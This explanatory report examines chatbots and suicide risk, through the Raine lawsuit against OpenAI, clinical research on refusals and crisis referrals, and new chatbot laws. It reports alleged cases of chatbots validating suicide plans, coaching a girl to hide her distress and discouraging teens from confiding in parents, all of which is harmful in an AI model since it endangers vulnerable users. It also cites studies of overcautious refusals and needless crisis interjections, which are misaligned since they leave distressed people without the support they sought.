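The family's case centres on a series of changes to the rules OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's behaviour. Under the 2022 rules, ChatGPT was to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI introduced new rules. ChatGPT was to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put it in a section about taking extra care in risky situations, though the rules still forbade ChatGPT to encourage or enable self-harm.

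Edelson PC argues that OpenAI dropped a strict refusal rule to keep people talking, and that the new instructions contradicted each other. The documented wording of the rules supports only part of this argument. A person who writes that they feel suicidal is not asking for content that promotes self-harm, so the 2022 rule did not clearly require ChatGPT to refuse every conversation about suicide. And if ChatGPT behaved as the family alleges, it broke the newer rules too. The lawyers have a good answer to this second point, which is that a model that must stay in the conversation has many more chances to break the rule against enabling harm. OpenAI also knew, by August 2025 at the latest, that its safeguards were weakest in long conversations.

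They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and did nothing to stop it. Of the 377 messages flagged for self-harm, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, yet the systems never ended a conversation as a result. If accurate, these figures show that OpenAI had information it could have acted on.

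Another of the complaint's statistics is much weaker. By the lawyers' count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times, but a chatbot writes long replies, and every referral to a suicide hotline could add to its total.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's caution could wear away in long conversations. Edelson PC calls that explanation a "distraction" from OpenAI's change of rules and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning even at the start of an exchange. Both place the failure inside the system, but they disagree about whether its caution wore away by accident or OpenAI removed it on purpose.

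#### OpenAI's defence

In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company called the death devastating but denied that ChatGPT caused it. It said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and about cries for help that people around him had ignored. It also said he had obtained information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service.

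OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said it "tries to find fault in everyone else", PC Gamer reported. The point about terms of use is a poor safety argument, because a rule that forbids a suicidal teenager to talk about suicide protects him only if he obeys it, and he is especially unlikely to have read it.

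The company's complaint about selective quotation deserves more weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the family had presented portions of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only a selected portion sealed. The 377 flagged messages and the 100 referrals are each one side's count from the same record, and no court has ruled on either.

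#### Where the case stands

Nobody disputes that Adam used ChatGPT or that he died by suicide, and OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can fail in long exchanges. The claims that ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death and that OpenAI knowingly traded safety for engagement remain allegations.

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits, Focal News reported. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

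A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service. If the judge agrees, product liability law would not apply, and the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence. They could then lose their most direct route to a ruling on the design itself. They would also have to prove causation, but California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so the Raines would not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause.

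### What 100 referrals prove

OpenAI presents the referrals as evidence that ChatGPT tried to direct Adam to help. His parents' side can use the number of referrals to argue that they do not work when the rest of the conversation is harmful. Edelson PC alleges that the instruction to keep talking undercut any suggestion of outside help.

If the rest of the conversation has persuaded a user that the chatbot understands him better than anyone, he has little reason to contact somebody else. He may also start to skip referrals after seeing the same message dozens of times. On this reasoning, a 101st referral would have added almost nothing, whereas a chatbot that stopped validating his plans would have changed what he read every day. By the two sides' counts, even if each of 100 referrals had answered a different flagged message, 277 flagged messages would have received none, although some may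 not have needed one.

The reply is that one case can't show what would have happened otherwise. Adam might have died if he had never used ChatGPT, or he might have died sooner without the referrals. Lawsuits give a skewed sample, because someone who rang a crisis line at a chatbot's suggestion and recovered has no reason to sue. Dohnány and colleagues, who favour changes to the systems, accept that it is difficult to infer causality from such reports. In another of the coordinated cases, lawyers say that a 15-year-old who died in April 2026 had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI could not point to years of earlier risk, but we still couldn't know whether the boy would have died without the chatbot.

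This objection is strong against the claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but much weaker against the demand for redesign. A company doesn't need proof that its chatbot caused a death to conclude that the chatbot should not encourage suicide, and OpenAI's own rules already prohibited this. The objection also applies to OpenAI's defence, because if a single case cannot establish that the harmful replies changed the outcome, it also cannot establish that the referrals helped.

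Edelson PC most wants ChatGPT to go back to firmly refusing to engage with self-harm. Its lawyers cite an open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or to 988. That would stop the harmful replies whatever the user did, but the user would still have to seek help.

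## The case against deflecting people to hotlines

Adam Raine's parents want ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. Many clinicians and researchers think refusal can also do harm, especially when the chatbot abruptly ends the conversation. They want the chatbot to stay in the conversation and help.

Critics of deflecting people to hotlines still want chatbots to refuse some requests. Whiteside, in Psychiatric Times, asks for "hard stops on encouraging harm" and on language that romanticises suicide, although she wants chatbots to act as bridges to other people. A chatbot can refuse such content without ending the conversation, and the dispute is about whether it should keep talking.

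### Why clinicians object to the hard stop

In therapy, ending treatment suddenly, without a transition, counts as abandonment, which professional ethics forbid. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) apply this idea to chatbots. Someone may spend hours confiding in a chatbot that sounds warm before they mention suicide. If it then switches to a stock message, they may feel rejected for having spoken and be less willing to tell anyone else.

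Therapists also impose limits in a crisis, but Ni and Yang do not call this abandonment, because a good therapist explains the decision and stays involved. They want chatbots to do the same, and to explain their limits early, before any crisis. If a risky subject came up, the chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings and say plainly that a safety rule restricts what it can discuss, and that the user has done nothing wrong. It would then offer at least two options, such as a grounding exercise or drafting a message to someone they trust, and help with whichever the user chose.

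Ni and Yang accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, because it has no professional accountability and its users have not given informed consent to treatment. Their comparison explains why an abrupt ending might hurt, but not how often it does. Their main illustration is one anonymous social media post, and they have not tested their alternative.

Saltz and Leibowicz likewise warn that cutting off a conversation may mean "effectively abandoning a user in a moment of crisis". They suggest that how a chatbot makes a referral matters as much as whether it makes one, citing research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals.

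Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, argues in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy and stigma. Avoiding the subject also doesn't make anyone stop wanting to die. *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a research summary by the therapist-training institute Sentio, reports that clinicians who ask about suicide directly do not plant the idea and may make it less likely.

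The chatbot in Sentio's study disengaged without formally refusing. Its first reply had about an 85% chance of naming the risk when a user mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, but a 27% chance when the user mentioned past suicidal thoughts. 41% of its replies gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, so users could not count on getting a referral in place of a conversation.

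Some clinicians disagree, including the psychiatrist Allen Frances. Freedenthal quotes him as thinking that suicidal patients should not use chatbots, because chatbots tend to validate users and this can turn impulses into action. Freedenthal herself would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if its developers can train it not to encourage or assist suicide. That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's 2024 instruction that ChatGPT stay in conversations about self-harm was close to what critics of the hard stop want, and the Raines blame it for their son's suicide.

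Chatbots could respond differently to a user who discloses distress than to one who persistently probes about suicide. A researcher interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *how close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) said models should not "penalize individuals for sharing an emotional state". He thought repeated attempts to approach the subject of suicide from different angles could justify a different response.

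### What users say about being turned away

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, then interviewed ten of the professionals and six of the users. Of the 32 users, 13 had experienced a refusal, which the study defined as the chatbot declining outright or steering the conversation elsewhere.

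In the interviews, one woman said she felt shame when a chatbot told her she had raised something inappropriate. A man who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend felt he was losing that friend. Another man had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and found it infantilising when the chatbot told him to see a doctor.

Softer wording did not always help. The woman who had felt ashamed came to prefer outright refusals, because she could at least tell when she had triggered a rule. She said a disguised change of subject "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you".

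The survey ratings are much milder. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Across both groups, participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). The researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are over-represented, so a more representative selection might have scored higher. Several of the refusals also had nothing to do with suicide.

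One professional said that giving people only a crisis number could make them feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Even so, the professionals generally preferred that a chatbot refer people elsewhere rather than handle a crisis itself. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which made the advice easier to follow.

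In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed a different group of 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About a third (32%) could not reach a professional or a friend at the time, a similar share feared that people would judge them, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. The most common use was venting (44%).

Afterwards, 60% took a step that crisis specialists would encourage: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent grew frustrated at being told repeatedly to call, and eventually went to sleep.

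These answers suggest that a chatbot can lead people towards human help without first sending them to a helpline. They do not show that the chatbot caused the 60% to act, because the survey did not compare them with people who had nobody to talk to or who met a hard stop. The researchers recruited through a mental health charity and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis, 79% of whom were satisfied with the conversation they described. The survey also could not include anyone who had died in their crisis. Only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts, so the results are better evidence about acute distress in general than about the cases that worry lawmakers most.

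### When safety habits disrupt therapy

A more radical criticism is that safety training itself makes a chatbot's replies worse. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient recounts a frightening memory in detail and keeps their attention on it, learning from experience that the distress is bearable. A therapist who interrupts with comfort helps the patient avoid the memory, which is the habit the treatment tries to break.

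The models often interrupted patients to tell them they were safe, draw their attention back to the room or suggest a crisis line. One model sometimes responded to a memory as if it were a live emergency and told the patient to contact the authorities. Three other AI models judged the replies and flagged them for inserting crisis resources 274 times in about 3,000 judgments. A single reply could receive up to three of these flags.

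The researchers also tested the four models on an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy in which a patient learns to question an unhelpful thought. All four did well on 146 ordinary examples. The researchers then made 29 harder versions by adding a mention of distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to routine problems.

| Model | Exposure therapy: flags for inserting crisis resources | Exposure therapy: appropriateness in 175 scenarios short of imminent risk but with signs of deterioration | Thought exercise with added distress: score for avoiding unneeded safety content |
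|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 0.48 | 0.84 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, every model scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging the patient's distress in the same 175 scenarios, so a reply could sound caring and still be poor therapy. Three models' appropriateness scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 when risk was imminent, but only six scenarios tested this.

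BN and colleagues conclude that the same failure occurs in both therapies, but their results don't support this. Sonnet inserted the fewest crisis resources in exposure therapy and the most safety content in the thought exercise, while Gemini did the reverse. Sonnet's supposed fault in the thought exercise was also mild. It acknowledged the thoughts of self-harm, completed the exercise and then checked on the patient's safety. Gatekeeper training teaches people to ask about safety, so the low score may reflect the marking scheme more than the model.

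The study also did not test a version of each model without safety training, so it cannot show that the training caused the problem. No clinician checked the scores, and the AI judges were unanimous about appropriateness only 53% of the time. The results are a useful warning to companies that build therapy products, because a model can easily mistake necessary distress for an emergency. They apply much less to someone who is alone and suicidal at night, for whom a crisis number may be appropriate.

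### Whether lawsuits make chatbots blunter

In the opinion article *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Miers and law student Yeh write that fear of being sued pushes companies towards unhelpful replies. No company can prevent every suicide among its users. If the law blames a company for any conversation later linked to a death, they argue, it will choose whichever reply looks safest in court, such as giving the 988 number to people who have not mentioned suicide or ending the conversation.

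Someone who is miserable but not suicidal may feel ashamed and stop confiding when a chatbot deflects them to a hotline. Miers and Yeh also expect companies to spend less on detecting suicide risk if detecting it adds to their legal risk. They cite as a precedent social media services that have restricted talk of suicide under regulatory pressure and driven it into places with less oversight.

*Raine* gives their prediction some support. OpenAI cited its 100 referrals in its defence, so referrals evidently have some value in a lawsuit. The family's lawyers are demanding firmer refusals. Speaking of Suicide reports that after the first suits, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s, even in fiction.

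Chatbot apps also give fewer direct answers than the models they run on. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* compared replies in the public apps with those software developers get by connecting to the models directly. Developers got a direct answer to 91.2% of therapeutic questions, such as requests for advice, while app users still got one to 72.4%. Concern about liability may be part of the reason for the difference, but so may clinical caution or fear of bad publicity.

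OpenAI's conduct towards adults fits the prediction less well. While facing a growing number of lawsuits, it has added alerts that go to a user's chosen contacts and worked on detecting gradual risk, both investments that liability is supposed to discourage. The Raines also accuse ChatGPT of encouraging and assisting their son's suicide, which is a different complaint from failing to save him. A company can reduce its exposure to that claim by preventing its chatbot from encouraging suicide, which doesn't require a hard stop. Miers and Yeh concede that blunt replies would still leave companies open to blame.

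The remedy they suggest, a liability shield like Section 230, is weaker than their diagnosis. Section 230 is the US law that generally protects online services from being sued over what their users post, but a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system. Social media companies restricted talk of suicide even though they already had Section 230, which suggests that a shield would not prevent blunt responses. A broad shield would also protect a careless company as fully as a careful one.

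Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, propose a narrower protection, limited to developers who can show that their product follows design guidelines for crisis support. This would keep some pressure on companies to improve. But it is hard to know what the guidelines should require. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* found no research that followed young users over time to see how chatbot conversations affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help.

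### The chatbot as a community helper

Kaveladze and colleagues would base their guidelines on gatekeepers, whom they also call community helpers. They want a chatbot to offer immediate support and work with the user towards human help that is realistic for that person.

Suppose a 19-year-old writes at one in the morning that her parents have thrown her out and she doesn't want to be here any more. A chatbot with a hard stop would give her a crisis number. A community-helper chatbot would ask directly whether she was thinking of suicide and whether she meant to act that night. If she had suicidal thoughts but no plan, it would keep talking with her. It might ask where she could sleep, help her write to an aunt she trusts and find a housing service that opens in the morning.

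It could also offer to draw up a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would explain its privacy practices and tell her that a trained person would be more reliable. If she meant to act that night, it would urge her to get emergency care even if she objected.

The argument is that someone who confides in a chatbot already wants some kind of help but may not be ready to call a stranger. Ajmani and colleagues use the term "preparedness-building" for the work between wanting help and contacting someone, which includes deciding whom to contact (a crisis line is still an option) and what to say.

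The proposal depends on a model that can judge the answers to its questions and stay careful throughout, but OpenAI's safeguards have been weakest in long conversations. Even a conversation with no unsafe replies can do harm. Morrin and his co-authors warn that users can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Unlike a human helper, a chatbot is available all night.

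Kaveladze and colleagues recognise the danger of over-reliance and say younger children need stricter safeguards. They also raise a problem with companion chatbots. If a teenager's chatbot has played a zany alien friend for months, a sudden change to a sober helper could be jarring, but so could staying in character during a crisis intervention. They have no trial results showing that the approach works in a chatbot. Several of them worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide-prevention training, so their request for legal protection deserves some caution.

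### The thirty Replika users

Miers and Yeh, like Freedenthal, cite a survey that seems to show chatbots saving lives. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues questioned 1,006 adult students in late 2021 who had all used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Because they volunteered this, it is less likely that they were saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

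The students' accounts deserve serious attention, but they cannot establish how many attempts Replika prevented. As in Adam's case, nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. The study's comparison group was the other 976 Replika users, so it cannot show how the thirty differed from students who never used the app. People who found Replika useless or harmful may well have quit within the first month, and the survey excluded anyone who did.

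Nobody asked every student about suicide, so 3% is not a reliable rate. Others may have had the same experience without mentioning it, or may have felt worse after using Replika. The thirty students spoke of not attempting suicide, and someone can decide against an attempt but still have suicidal thoughts. Yet the paper's abstract says Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", and the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* repeats that version.

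The survey is also poor evidence against referrals. At the time, Replika had scripts written by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users to human services, including a crisis line, when they typed keywords about suicidal thoughts. Some of the thirty may have received those referrals, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the referrals from that of the companionship.

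## The case for legal duties, age limits and bans

Miers and Yeh fear that the threat of lawsuits makes chatbots respond more crudely to users in distress. Many legislators, state attorneys general and child-safety groups worry more about leaving safety decisions to companies.

The best argument for legal requirements is that they bind competing companies alike. A company that shortens sessions or makes its chatbot less intimate on its own may lose users to one that doesn't. OpenAI came close to conceding this when eight states sued it in October 2026. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company's spokesperson asked for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company".

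Companies can also weaken voluntary protections, as the Raines accuse OpenAI of doing, or, like DeepSeek, publish none. A law would set a minimum for every company.

The argument is strongest for children, who can't be expected to notice that they are becoming dependent. Their parents often can't step in, because many young people tell nobody that they ask chatbots for mental health advice. Common Sense Media concluded in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion chatbots. More than 20 organisations and 300 mental health practitioners endorsed New York's 2026 bill to restrict these chatbots, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill.

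### California's first law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general-purpose assistant could therefore fall within the definition if people also confide in it.

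As enacted in 2025, the law gave operators these duties:

1. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not.
2. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
3. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI. At least every three hours of continuing use, it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against the chatbot telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct.
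4. The operator must tell all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.
5. From July 2027, it must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many crisis referrals it issued and what protocols it uses.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

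The second duty combines both kinds of protection. Preventing harmful content requires a better model or a guardrail, but the only step the law specifies is a referral. An operator could easily add a banner, then argue in court about whether it had done enough to prevent the content.

The reporting duty produces referral counts that are hard to interpret. A high count could mean that many users are in distress, that detection works well or that a filter is oversensitive. It also doesn't show whether anyone called the service they were referred to. Operators must also report their protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions", which could encourage the hard stop that many clinicians oppose.

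An earlier version of the bill would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it. A later legislative analysis reported that lawmakers replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted some video games and smart speakers, and that the bill lost some supporters as a result. The final law also omits the ban on reward systems but keeps the referral and reminders. Duties directed at users, like these, are probably easier to pass because they leave most of the product unchanged.

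### Adam's Law

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. It amends the section of SB 243 that contains the crisis protocol and the rules for minors, and adds a new chapter. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

A California law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents and could be held liable for failing to act, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

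A time limit is a developer-level fix because it ends the session whether or not the child wants to stop, but a parental alert is still a user-side measure.

California also revived the audits. Developers must work out how a chatbot could endanger children, show what they have done to remove those dangers and have an outside auditor check the product, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The bill's digest listed July 2027 as the start date. An audit could reveal a fault that no user would notice, such as a chatbot becoming less cautious after 200 messages, though it would not protect anyone directly.

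The bill had broad support. The state Senate passed an earlier version 39 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), and OpenAI backed the law. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the March draft unless lawmakers amended it, but still called the bill "an important step in the right direction" in *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026).

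### New York's two laws

New York was the first state to require certain safeguards for AI companions, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. Its first law took effect in November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction (though this is required no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

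This law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three, so a company could argue that a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions falls outside the law. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, even if people confide in them. It does not define "reasonable efforts".

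New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, is much stricter. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for tools that can't respond outside a narrow purpose. From January 2027, it will ban twelve kinds of design feature for minors:

- Four concern what the chatbot appears to be. It may not suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, present replies as its own opinions or emotional appeals, or deceive minors about being a machine.
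- Three concern how it builds attachment. It may not flatter the user or be sycophantic, ask unprompted questions about their emotions, or put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails.
- One concerns memory. It may not use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
- Three concern dangerous content. It may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, encourage secrecy or isolation, or produce sexually explicit material.
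- The last lets the attorney general ban further features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

Almost all of this requires changes by the developer. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't specify whether a violation is one reply, one user or one feature. If each sycophantic reply counted as a violation, 1,000 of them could cost a company up to $25 million.

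Two of the bans could make a suicidal teenager less safe. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday that she is thinking of suicide, then asks it an ambiguous question on Tuesday. The memory rule would forbid the chatbot from using what she said on Monday, and it has no exception for safety. OpenAI, by contrast, has been working on a system that becomes more careful because of what a user disclosed earlier.

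The ban on unprompted emotional questions could also discourage companies from letting a chatbot ask whether she is suicidal, a question that gatekeeper training recommends. If she had written that she wished she wouldn't wake up, the question would probably count as a direct response and be lawful. If she had written only that she was tired of everything, a cautious company might not let the chatbot ask. The attorney general can issue regulations under the law, which could settle both problems.

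### Limits on AI therapy and rules abroad

Illinois regulates therapy rather than companionship through its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025. The Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions on its own. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

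The Illinois law prevents companies from selling a chatbot as a therapist, as professional bodies had wanted. It has much less effect on people who confide in general-purpose assistants, because it exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and companies can say their assistants offer none. The makers of Ash, an app designed for mental health support, stopped offering it in Illinois, while ChatGPT stayed available. The law may therefore move some people from a specialised product to one with less clinical input.

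China's internet regulator proposed much more interventionist draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, an employee would take over the conversation and the provider would contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not design chatbots to make users dependent or replace human contact.

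The human takeover would come close to a warm handoff, but it would require a large trained staff, and an employee would read a conversation the user may have thought was private. People who avoid helplines because they fear losing control might well avoid such a chatbot too.

Australia's online safety codes have covered AI companions since March 2026. They require age checks where a chatbot could expose children to sexual or self-harm material.

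The table sorts the main duties by who has to act before the protection works.

| Duty | Who gets the protection | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral (California and New York, 2025) | All users of companion chatbots | User-side |
| Preventing suicide and self-harm content (California, 2025) | All users of companion chatbots | Developer-level, possibly through a guardrail |
| Reminders every three hours (California and New York, 2025) | Known minors in California, all users in New York | User-side |
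| Alerts to parents (California, 2026) | Minors | User-side |
| Time limits (California, 2026) | Minors | Developer-level |
| Risk assessments and audits (California, 2026) | Minors, indirectly | Neither, but may lead to developer-level fixes |
| Twelve banned features (New York, 2026) | Minors and users of unknown age | Developer-level |
| Ban on unlicensed AI therapy (Illinois, 2025) | Everyone in the state | Developer-level, through access |
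| Human takeover (China, 2025 draft) | Users who mention suicide or self-harm | Developer-level |
| Reminder after two hours (China, 2025 draft) | All users | User-side |

In the United States, the 2025 laws on companion chatbots relied mainly on referrals and reminders. The 2026 laws require far more of developers, but mostly for minors. They do little for adults with psychosis or suicidal thoughts unless companies apply the same protections to everyone.

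### Establishing a user's age

The break reminders in SB 243 applied only when an operator knew that a user was a minor, which gave companies a reason not to find out. Adam's Law and New York's second law remove that reason. In New York, operators may not offer the banned features to any user until they have used an approved method to establish that the user is an adult. They can rely on a user's own statement about age only if the user says they are a minor.

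Character.AI went further than any of these laws required at the time. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company said it would identify minors with its own age-estimation model and outside verification tools.

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates age from signals such as how long an account has existed, when the person is active and how they use the chatbot. It gives likely minors a version with more protections. Adults wrongly given this version can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

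In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from faces. The best program was off by about three years on average on one set of photographs. That is accurate enough to tell a 12-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Identity documents are more accurate, but some teenagers and adults don't have any, and a child can borrow a parent's.

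Even small error rates also affect many people. Suppose that a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and that its system correctly identifies 90% of the minors and 95% of the adults. It would treat 10,000 minors as adults, who would lose every protection that depends on age. It would also treat 45,000 adults as minors, so a third of the people in the restricted version would be there by mistake. Making the system more cautious would catch more minors but restrict more adults.

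The company could avoid these errors by giving everyone the same protections, as Adam's Law allows. This works well for protections that would also benefit adults, such as less sycophancy, but is harder to justify for time limits or parental alerts.

### What the courts have decided

By early December 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a user's suicide or self-harm. The most important ruling outside *Raine* came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into a harmful dependence.

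On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims in the suit against Character.AI to go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI had argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the suit, but she was not prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

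This ruling helped other families because it showed that a design claim against a chatbot could survive a motion to dismiss. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to Sewell's death. No jury will decide those questions either, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms.

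Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) said the company hoped to find a buyer and would otherwise wind the platform down. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", so lawsuits were only part of the stated cause. The threat of damages works poorly against a firm that is running out of money, because bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants competing with its other creditors.

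In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and the Canadian province of British Columbia followed in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that these states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

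State lawsuits against OpenAI can focus on how the company designed and described ChatGPT for all users, rather than on what caused a single death. Iowa alleges that OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe even though the chatbot coaches people towards suicide. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with parents or friends. Similar state claims over social media led Meta to accept an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures in August 2026, but that settlement does not bind Meta's competitors.

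OpenAI points to its teen safeguards and break reminders, and says that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the teenagers at greatest risk. If 99 teenagers used it for 12 minutes a day and one used it for four hours, the average would still be just over 14 minutes.

In the newest major case, a North Carolina family sued Google in California on 2 November 2026 on behalf of a 13-year-old girl, called Emma in the complaint. They allege that Gemini, which she reached through Google search on a school laptop, convinced her that she had serious psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the school's monitoring software eventually flagged a document she was writing and sent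 an alert that allowed adults to intervene, while Google's products sent no alert. No court has ruled on these allegations.

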